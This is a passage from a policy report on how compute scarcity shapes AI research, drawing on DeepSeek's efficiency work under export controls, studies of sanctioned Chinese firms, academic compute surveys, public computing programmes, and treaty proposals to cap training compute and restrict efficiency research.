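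But laboratories with plenty of chips did much the same. Researchers at Google developed the modern mixture of experts years before the controls, along with multi-query attention, which saves memory in the same place as latent attention. Zhao and colleagues credit the idea of predicting several tokens at once to earlier work from Meta. Meta switched to a mixture of experts, trained with 8-bit numbers, for Llama 4 in April 2025. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, released that August, is also a mixture of experts, with most of its parameters stored in about 4 bits each. American companies publish less about their best models than DeepSeek does, so Chinese laboratories may look more devoted to efficiency, relative to American ones, than they are.

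DeepSeek's habit of economizing on hardware also predates the controls. In 2021 High-Flyer built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, which it could then buy freely. It chose the version with slower links because it was cheaper, and wrote its own software to compensate. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the cluster came close to the performance of Nvidia's standard system at half the cost. The H800 later posed nearly the same problem of slow links, and Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of the work on the A100 cluster.

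Any company that cannot spend as much as the leaders faces the same pressure to save money. Zhao and colleagues identify the cost of large clusters as the barrier for smaller teams, and mention DeepSeek and the French company Mistral as start-ups trying to overcome it. No export control kept Mistral from buying Nvidia's best chips, and it had released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before DeepSeek's V3. Companies that sell access to a model also gain whenever it becomes cheaper to run. DeepSeek more than halved its prices when it introduced sparse attention.

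In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. This makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek had plenty of compute, but it also shows that Liang would have used more chips if he could. DeepSeek's paper on V3.2 similarly attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having had fewer training operations than the leading American models, and says that the company intends to scale up pre-training. DeepSeek has pursued both efficiency and scale, as Pilz and colleagues would expect.

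Export controls are not needed to explain why Chinese laboratories chose mixture-of-experts models and low precision, since companies made the same choices whether or not they had enough chips. The controls probably do explain much of the effort that went into hiding slow communication and running models on Huawei's processors. They may also have made Chinese laboratories adopt known methods sooner or push them further, but showing this would require a comparison with similar laboratories that had enough chips. Mistral is only one company, and smaller Western laboratories differ from DeepSeek in too many other ways to provide that comparison.

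V3 is also an imperfect example because DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal to buy until October 2023 and that compute as fast as an H100. It shows what a capable team did with about 2,000 fast chips and slow links between them. It is much weaker evidence of what would follow from a deep cut in the number of operations a laboratory can perform, which most proposed caps would bring. Models that Chinese companies developed after the stricter rules are better evidence, but by then the companies were also renting chips abroad.

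### Two studies of sanctioned firms

Economists have measured how earlier American restrictions affected innovation in Chinese companies. Two careful studies reach opposite results.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a rule of June 2007 that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The first draft of the rule, from 2006, listed 77 categories of product. After a review, BIS removed 18 of them and controlled the other 59. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the ones BIS removed, before and after the rule:

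effect = change among firms exposed to the rule − change among the comparison firms

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the growth of the Chinese economy. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

The rule cut exposed firms' imports of controlled products from the United States by 89.5% compared with the other firms, and their imports of these products from the whole world by 55.4%, so other suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The exposed firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%. But the firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%.

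Chinese suppliers of the controlled products also responded, filing 361% more related patent applications. The base was very low, at about 0.02 applications per firm a year, and the increase was 0.07. Applications on other subjects hardly changed, so the suppliers concentrated on the products the United States had stopped selling.

The main result holds up in several checks but is weaker in others. Patents that the Chinese office later granted also increased, which makes it less likely that firms were merely filing worthless applications or copying foreign inventions. When Liu and colleagues matched each exposed firm to a similar one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. A method that requires complete data for every year gave similar results, but it left too few firms for most of the estimates to be significant. The comparison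 may also reflect Chinese policy, because BIS kept the products with the greatest military value on its list, and Beijing may have subsidised research on those products for the same reason. The economists had to identify suppliers from business relationships recorded in 2014, seven years after the rule, when firms that had innovated successfully were more likely to be supplying the exposed companies.

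The other study, the World Bank's *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), looked at the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The researchers identified 182 sanctioned Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database and compared those added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned firms in the same sector that had a similar patenting record. The two groups had followed parallel paths before the sanctions.

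After a firm was added to the list, its patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when Cao and colleagues weighted patents by how often later inventors cited them. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed somewhat more patents than before. Applications fell less at the sanctioned firms with the most earlier patents.

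The sanctions also hurt unsanctioned Chinese firms. Patenting by these firms fell in the sanctioned firms' technical fields and in fields that build on that technology, but rose modestly in the fields that the technology draws on.

| | Rule of 2007 | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| What the US restricted | Particular products | Particular firms, and technology as well as goods |
| Firms studied | Importers of the products | Large, established innovators |
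| Patents counted | Inventions and utility models | Inventions only |
| Effect on affected firms | 41.3% more applications | 9.9% fewer |
| Effect on suppliers | Strong rise in related patents | Modest rise in fields upstream |

Several of these differences could explain the disagreement. The most important is probably that firms on the Entity List lost partners as well as goods, and those partners had been a source of ideas that the firms could not easily replace. Under the 2007 rule, a company could no longer buy a component, but its engineers could still talk to American colleagues while they looked for a substitute. The firms also started from different positions. An importer that had done little research could increase it quickly, whereas a company like Huawei was already near the frontier and had more to lose from isolation.

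The economists counted utility models, a Chinese form of patent for small technical improvements that is easier to obtain than a full invention patent. Including them may explain part of the gap by raising the measured response to the 2007 rule. It cannot explain the whole gap, because granted invention patents rose too.

The two studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. Both find more innovation among upstream suppliers that can provide what the United States has withheld, and among firms that lost access to American goods but kept their American partners. These findings suggest that chip controls should stimulate Chinese chip design most. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites another study, of thirty semiconductor companies, in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents.

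The comparison is less secure for AI laboratories. The chip controls mostly resemble the 2007 rule because they withhold a product, although BIS has also put some AI developers on the Entity List, including Z.ai in January 2025. But a manufacturer that loses a component can still use its workshops to design a substitute, whereas a laboratory that loses chips can run fewer experiments. Neither study can show how much the loss of experiments offsets the stronger incentive to innovate.

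Neither study measures topics in AI. Both count patents, while laboratories such as DeepSeek announce their methods mainly in papers and published models. The first study's data end in 2013, and the second's also end before the chip controls. Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of the controls on what Chinese AI researchers work on. Comparing papers from before and after October 2022 would not isolate it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rules, and ChatGPT changed the subjects of AI research in every country, whether or not that country could buy the chips.

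## Surveys, publication records and public computing programmes

University researchers have had much less compute than leading AI companies for years, so their publications and survey answers show what people work on when chips are scarce. Their position differs from that of laboratories under a general cap on compute, because companies still train large models and academics can use the ones they release.

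### From training models to borrowing them

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models, most of them highly cited or record-setting. It counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers produced 81% of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that came out that year, companies made 16 without outside partners and universities made one.

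These figures show who does large-scale work, but not that academics changed what they do. "Large-scale" is relative to other models of the same period, so a university group that used the same amount of compute every year would have dropped out of the top quarter as companies spent more.

Publication topics are somewhat better evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 subfields of machine learning, from 2012 to 2021, for terms such as "large-scale" and "GPU" (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip). When these terms became 10% more common in a subfield, the share of its papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. In language modelling the fall was 2.76%. Academics may have left these subjects, but the share could also have fallen without any academic changing topic, if companies moved into the subjects or academics started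 writing papers with company researchers.

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that academics are turning to open models that companies have trained. Their example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. At NeurIPS, a major AI conference, papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. The count includes papers by company researchers, so it indicates how useful a released model can be but doesn't measure how many academics gave up training their own.

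*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers, most of them doctoral students, at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more. Between 70 and 80% used their chips to fine-tune models, run them or train small ones, and 57% analysed existing models. Only 17% pre-trained their own models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Most wanted to run more expensive experiments. The team recruited respondents through word of mouth, social media and academic chat groups, which may have attracted people with complaints about their hardware.

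Eight A100 chips, at the upper end of what these academics had, perform about 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a month at half their peak speed. They would need more than two and a half years to perform the 10²³ FLOP typical of the 2024 innovations in Barnett's study.

Much of this work uses little of the university's own compute but is not research into efficiency. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama takes few chips because Meta has already used many to train it. As with distillation, if a cap bound every developer, there would eventually be no larger models to adapt, so the field as a whole could not cope with scarcity this way.

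Khandelwal and colleagues responded as the theory of induced innovation predicts. They tested combinations of known techniques to see how quickly academics could pre-train models on the hardware they have. Training Pythia-1B, a small open language model, originally took 64 chips three days, or 192 chip-days. Extrapolating from a few timed training steps, they estimated that four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days, or 72 chip-days, with the best combination. They kept the training recipe the same, so the saving came from using the chips better and not from a method that learns more per operation.

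One technique they used comes from ZeRO, which Barnett's hardware cap would have excluded. Small laboratories can therefore lose helpful methods if nobody is allowed a large machine.

### How often compute is the obstacle

The largest survey on this question, reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), suggests that most researchers worry more about people and data than about computing power. It received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States, most of them in June 2022. Two thirds of those who completed it worked at universities.

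| | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First thing they would spend a doubled budget on | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute. About 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute in the previous two years, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Such revisions can change the research without changing its topic, as when a researcher trains a smaller model than planned or compares three methods instead of ten.

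Researchers who used the most compute were the exception: they worried more about having enough of it in future, and academics among them worried most. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who like large experiments go into subjects that require them. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone like this would report losing few projects to a shortage of compute, even though they had chosen their projects to avoid it. The survey therefore probably understates how much compute affects the choice of topic.

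The survey is also old, since respondents answered a few months before ChatGPT came out, and companies have enormously increased their spending on compute since. Of the respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the last decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next. For better algorithms, the figure rose from 31% to 53%.

A year earlier, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 312 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 57.4% said that lack of compute had kept them from running important experiments in the previous year. This conflicts less with Gelles and colleagues' findings than it appears to, because respondents could answer yes after missing a single experiment, and language research was already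 among the more compute-intensive fields.

Both surveys found a smaller difference between universities and companies than most accounts of a "compute divide" imply. Gelles and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two sectors in the chip-hours people had used for their most compute-intensive project. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that in NeurIPS 2021 papers, teams with industry members reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did.

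Part of the explanation is that a chip-hour on an old chip counts the same as one on a new chip. The other part is that a few groups have most of the hardware. Of the 229 people who told Lee and colleagues how many chips they could use, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people could use 85.6% of all the chips reported. A few very large clusters can raise the industry average without giving the typical company researcher much more computing power.

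Peer review can push researchers towards larger experiments than they would choose. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 30.1% said that in the previous three years a reviewer had asked for experiments they could not afford. About two thirds considered the criticism unjustified, though they were judging criticism of their own papers. Nearly 90% said that if they had work on efficient methods, they would consider submitting it to a conference track for such work. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, introduced one in 2022.

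### Compute, acceptance and citations

Researchers would also have a reason to prefer large projects if conferences accepted them more readily or other researchers cited them more. Two recent studies look for these advantages in published papers.

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified 5,889 papers about foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, among 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. The median accepted paper used four chips, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used very many. Nearly half of the papers dealt with running finished models and about a third with adapting them. Only 13.3% dealt with pre-training, the one category that used significantly more chips than the others.

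Institutions with more chips had somewhat more citations per paper, and the relationship was stronger when Hao and colleagues measured the chips' combined speed instead of their number. The evidence on acceptance is weaker. Hao and colleagues claim in their introduction that greater access to chips was associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences. But only one of them, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects, so the comparison covers a single conference and just over 600 rejected or withdrawn papers. Those papers used less compute on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

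The hardware figures are also incomplete. Only about one paper in six stated how many chips the researchers had used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the number the first author gave them. The first author reported using more chips than the paper stated in 46% of cases, sometimes for experiments not included in the paper, and fewer chips in 15%.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used a larger collection of 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 papers that named both the model and the number of chips, they calculated

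hardware capability = number of chips × peak speed of one chip

for the largest set-up in the paper. The median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the speed of four A100s. Most of the growth came from newer chips and from set-ups of three to eight of them, not from a general move to large clusters.

From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capable hardware had 84 to 90% of the total hardware capability, but received 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. Chen and colleagues then estimated how outcomes varied with the amount of hardware, after adjusting for year, conference, topic, and the number of authors and organisations.

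| Outcome | Difference for a paper with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic in the same year | 3.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8) |
| Citation rank in a wider comparison by the database OpenAlex | 1.3 points higher (−0.5 to 3.0) |
| Expected number of citations | 61% higher |
| Chance of being among the most cited 10% | 3.8 points higher |
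| Chance of an award | 0.9 points higher, just short of statistical significance |

A paper at the 50th percentile of the ranking would thus move to between the 53rd and 54th. The 61% looks much larger, probably because a few very highly cited papers raise the expected number without moving the typical paper far up the ranking.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that hardware explains little of why some papers are cited more than others. Adding it to their main model accounted for only 0.42% more of the variation in citation rank. This is partly because citations are hard to predict from anything, so a 61% difference in expected citations can still be important. The words "does not ensure" in the paper's title are accurate, since most papers with a lot of hardware were not highly cited, but they are compatible with hardware giving a moderate advantage.

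Chen and colleagues compare papers within the same topic, so their estimates measure whether more computing power helps researchers who have already chosen a topic. Median hardware was high in work on language-model agents, code generation and language modelling, and low in work on syntax or sentiment analysis. If more chips allow a researcher to move from syntax to agents, and papers on agents attract more citations, the estimates don't include that benefit.

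### Why these are correlations

Groups with many chips usually have other advantages too, such as well-known authors, experienced engineers and a company that advertises their results. Chen and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences in a sample of 2,077 papers. Before adjustment, ten times the hardware was associated with a citation rank 3.13 points higher. The difference fell to 2.74 points after they accounted for the authors' earlier citations, institutional standing and collaboration patterns, and to 2.65 when they also considered whether the authors had released their code or data. These factors explain only about 15% of the original difference, but nobody can measure how good each idea was before the experiments began.

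Success can also lead to more computing power. Researchers whose earlier work attracted attention find it easier to win grants or get time on a company's cluster, and a laboratory may give more chips to a project that already looks promising.

The same problem affects the figures on topics. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute universities' lower use of compute partly to tight budgets and a lack of engineers, and partly to different aims. Companies value a small improvement in a well-explored area if it makes a product better, whereas academics look for new insights and spread their work over more subjects, and some of them would use few chips even if chips were free.

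A public computing programme could provide better evidence. If it received more good applications than it had chips for, it could choose among them by lottery and compare what the winners and losers worked on over the following years. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference in their topics would be an effect of the compute.

### What public programmes provide

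In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) reviewed public computing programmes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, and interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts. The programmes in the United States, Britain and the European Union differ in purpose and in who pays for them.

| | National AI Research Resource pilot (US) | AI Research Resource (UK) | EuroHPC (EU) |
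|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI research | AI research | Scientific computing in general, with newer priorities in AI |
| Funding | $30 million from the federal government and $80 million from companies | Government | Half from the EU, half from member states |
| Access | Aims to widen access to AI research, with outreach to smaller and lesser-known institutions | Researchers in Britain | Half of the capacity for researchers based in the EU; member states control the rest |

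The American pilot also offers subsidised access to companies' AI models. This suits academics who study or adapt existing models, but it makes them more dependent on the companies that train them.

Whether a programme favours large projects depends mostly on how it divides its capacity. If the American pilot spent all of its $110 million on compute at $2 per chip-hour, it could buy 55 million chip-hours. That is less than twice what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, but it would support about 9,500 projects that each used eight chips for a month. In practice, part of the money goes to other things, and companies contribute services instead of cash. According to Davies and Vipra, press coverage concentrates on huge installations, while most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters for development work.

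Detailed access rules could favour scale even in a programme that was open to everyone. If the smallest award were 50,000 chip-hours, a group that needed 5,760, enough for eight chips over a month, would have to stay away or invent a bigger project. A test of whether an applicant's program runs well on many chips could have a similar effect. Such tests usually compare the speed on many chips with the speed on one:

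parallel efficiency = speed on N chips ÷ (N × speed on one chip)

A program that runs 48 times as fast on 64 chips as on one has a parallel efficiency of 75%. Testing for parallel efficiency prevents waste on an expensive machine, but it doesn't measure how much a researcher learns from each operation. A clumsy method that spreads easily over 64 chips would pass, while a better method that needs only two chips would have no scaling to 64 chips to report.

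A research group that finds a way to do its work with half of its awarded computing time gains nothing from the saving if the remaining hours lapse. It might even receive less next time, as under the free allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose for companies. A programme could correct this by letting groups use the saved hours on later projects.

A cash grant rewards using less compute without any special rule, because a group that needs fewer chips can spend the money on hiring a student instead. Researchers seem to want this flexibility. When Gelles and colleagues asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. In the comments, one respondent argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need. Five others doubted that a government's machines would stay accessible, supported and up to date.

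Gelles and colleagues also warn that offering everyone compute could widen the gap between heavy and light users, since heavy users are the most likely to apply for it and to know how to use it. Davies and Vipra see a similar risk that programmes will keep serving researchers who already know how to use public machines. Many others lack the skills to use a supercomputer, so technical support and training may affect who benefits as much as the number of chips.

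### The preference for scale, and the case for large public machines

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) criticise the field's preference for scale in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, arguing that it reinforces itself. Researchers compete on a few benchmarks, and the easiest way to set a record is to use a larger model. Reviewers then expect experiments of that size. Most university laboratories can't afford them, so they seek access to companies' machines, which gives them less reason to question an approach that benefits those companies.

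They accept that scale is sometimes useful but argue that it draws attention away from research that doesn't need it. In medical image segmentation (outlining organs in a scan), a model that uses about 1 gigabyte of memory performs well, and larger ones improve little on it. For data in tables, which most businesses use, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. In a study of epilepsy patients, simple statistical regression predicted seizures after treatment as well as deep learning did.

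These examples support the claim that a lot of valuable research needs little compute. They are weaker evidence that scaling has stopped producing gains, because they concern specialised tasks, while the scaling laws that attract most of the investment describe general-purpose models. The publication records only partly support the idea that the field rewards large-scale work. Hao and colleagues found little difference in compute between accepted and rejected papers, and Chen and colleagues found a modest advantage in citations. The complaints about reviewers in the survey by Lee and colleagues support the idea better, as does the possibility that compute-intensive *topics* attract more attention.

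Varoquaux and colleagues also doubt that efficiency research will reduce demand for compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that began the current era of AI in 2012, showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and developers responded by buying far more graphics chips. Economists call this a rebound effect or Jevons paradox. Pilz and colleagues likewise argue that efficiency and scale go together. A cap would stop the rebound in total compute, but a public grant of chips would not.

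Davies and Vipra make a related criticism of public programmes. When governments buy AI hardware, much of the money goes to the same few suppliers, and vouchers for commercial cloud computing may subsidise companies that already dominate the market. A programme meant to give researchers an alternative to those companies can therefore strengthen them. Davies and Vipra still support public compute, but they recommend that governments attach conditions to its use and combine it with measures against market concentration.

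The main reply to these criticisms is that independent researchers can't check large models without large machines. Besiroglu and colleagues expect academics to contribute less to evaluating influential models as the gap in compute grows. Davies and Vipra add that researchers who want to work on ambitious projects leave universities for companies, which weakens outside assessment further.

Some models don't fit on academic hardware. Even at 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs slightly more memory than eight 80-gigabyte A100s provide. Compressing it further would make it fit, but researchers would then be studying a slightly different model. More chips don't always help, because 41% of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed couldn't use several machines together on their institution's cluster.

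This argument justifies machines that can run and modify the largest open models, which takes tens of chips rather than the thousands that trained them. It justifies bigger machines only for questions about training itself. For example, the success of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, led others to credit a particular training objective. Controlled experiments showed about three years later that they had given it too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on one approach too soon because so few groups could afford to pre-train models for comparison. More compute for universities might therefore have led to a wider range of methods, including cheaper ones.

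Besiroglu and colleagues would direct public compute to work that companies are likely to neglect. They list interpretability and safety, models for purposes with little commercial return (such as neglected tropical diseases), and risky research that combines ideas from different fields. A funder can support projects of any size on these subjects, so this approach would favour large projects only where the research question requires them.

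Conferences can also reduce the pressure to work at large scale, without buying chips. The Conference on Language Modeling tells reviewers to remember that most researchers lack access to large-scale compute. In its guidelines, it accepts that some results from small models will not hold for larger ones, but considers publishing them a worthwhile bet because others will.

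## Proposals to limit research as well as compute

Under a compute cap, researchers can still look for methods that achieve more with the compute they have. Such methods undermine a cap meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, so the strictest proposals limit research too. These proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) because it thinks such a system could wipe out humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" but warns that better algorithms and hardware would keep making it easier to train a dangerous model.

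### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's full text. The United States and China would lead the treaty, each with a veto, and it might last for decades. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist and describe their numbers as best guesses.

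| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exemption |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, with the same exception |
| Cluster faster than 16 H100 chips | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |

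The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's higher threshold, and crossing it would be illegal, whereas crossing the EU's threshold only brings extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the limit, as would 50 to 100 other models that existed by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but the separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them much.

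The limit on clusters is consistent with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, using 8-bit numbers, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. The draft's definition of a training run also covers more experiments than European law does. It applies to any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including large searches for the best settings, whereas the European Commission leaves out exploratory research.

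Article VIII deals with research directly. It restricts four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence, or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop such systems
- methods for training one model across many separate sites, or for staying under the treaty's thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
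- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent. Countries would be barred from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The article would permit and encourage research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

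It is unclear how much efficiency research this would stop. The article's wording covers only dramatic savings, but the drafters' commentary refers to all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a broader *Article VIII*, which restricts any improvement in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues would add those other kinds only if these seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

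Another provision, which may matter as much as the ban, would limit training runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list. Developers could not use a better method in a run of that size until the technical body approved it, even if it was discovered legally. This would remove much of the commercial reason to look for better methods.

### Why a fixed cap would not last

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, one of the treaty's drafters, argues for restricting research. He assumes that existing models, which people could keep using, are not catastrophically dangerous. As methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model.

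Lowering the limit on compute helps only while authorities can still monitor the machines involved. Barnett thinks control through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They doubt that anyone could monitor personal computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

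Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because a method remains usable once people know it. He rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but less so. He concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he leaves the scope of those restrictions open.

Barnett supports "a few months" by citing the published estimates of efficiency gains, but gives no calculation. How long a cap would last depends on which estimate is right and on how far the cap is from a dangerous level of compute. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty begins, and efficiency improves at a constant rate. The table shows how long it would be until the same capability needed only 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would leave unmonitored.

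| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The highest published estimate | 1.1 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 1.9 | Forethought, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.2 years |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, with compute held at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 years |

"A few months" is therefore right only at the highest rates of progress, or if the cap is set just below the danger level. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, the compute needed falls to a third in about three months. But the 60-fold rate was estimated from models catching up with others, and under a lasting cap nobody would be moving ahead. The two lowest rates may better describe progress under fixed compute, though they come from very small models. At those rates, a cap set at one-hundredth of the danger level could last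 for years without a research ban.

Scher and colleagues give two further reasons for limiting research that don't depend on the average rate of progress. First, progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite the estimate by Ho and colleagues that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar discovery might give regulators little warning. Second, a different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's neural networks, so the thresholds would not constrain it. Both are reasons to worry about a cap with a small margin, but they don't show how likely such a discovery would be if researchers had less compute for experiments.

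### Proposals that lower the cap instead

Other proposals accept that methods will improve and plan to adjust the cap. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose allowing a single international facility to develop advanced AI and prohibiting everyone else from training with more than a set amount of compute, for which they suggest 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, and the consortium would lower it as algorithms improved. Specialised systems for uses such as medical imaging or fraud detection could continue as before.

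MIRI's draft, written two years later, sets the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If MAGIC had begun in 2023 and lowered its threshold to match a threefold yearly gain, the threshold would have been about 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2025.

MAGIC would allow efficiency research but keep some of it secret. Its scientists might look for safer designs that match existing capabilities with a smaller neural network, since people don't yet understand how these networks work inside. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that developers could use such a method, if it became public, to make the largest existing models much more capable. They propose that the consortium review research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They acknowledge that centralising safety research could slow it, because a variety of groups and approaches would probably make faster progress.

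*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of chip tracking, licences and limits built into hardware that would let governments halt training above a compute threshold. An expert panel would meet regularly to update the threshold, using a broad set of capability tests. When a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the threshold. For example, if a score that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP now took 5 × 10²⁴, the panel might halve the threshold.

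Al Ramiah and colleagues use tests only to recalibrate the compute limit, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They do not want tests to trigger the pause directly, because tests can miss unknown dangers. Which tests to use remains an open question. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise provides for lowering its thresholds as algorithms improve.

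Under a fixed cap, a developer that finds a method to double its efficiency can train a better model. If regulators respond by halving the cap, the developer is back where it started, and competitors that haven't adopted the method are worse off. Developers as a group would gain little from better methods, as with the shrinking allowances in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme. A single developer could still gain by keeping its method secret, since regulators could not adjust for an improvement they didn't know about. Lowering the cap might therefore discourage publication more than research.

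Scher and colleagues would also lower their thresholds if necessary. The head of the technical body could lower them immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to the change. The body would test models trained with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP to see whether methods were improving despite the ban. In their plan, lower thresholds are a safeguard in case the research restrictions don't stop all progress, whereas in MAGIC and the pause-button proposal they are the main response to such progress.

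### Freedom of inquiry and the line between kinds of research

A ban on teaching or publishing a method restricts speech as well as industry. Scher and colleagues rely on American precedents, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. They acknowledge that the Act's constitutionality is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled.

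They also cite the rules that restricted the export of encryption methods until 1996. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, those rules forced American companies to sell weaker versions of their software abroad and provoked a protest movement. Activists printed encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program on the internet. The example shows that a government can impose such restrictions, but that they may not last once an industry depends on the research. Scher and colleagues concede that precedents show their measures are feasible but don't show that they would work.

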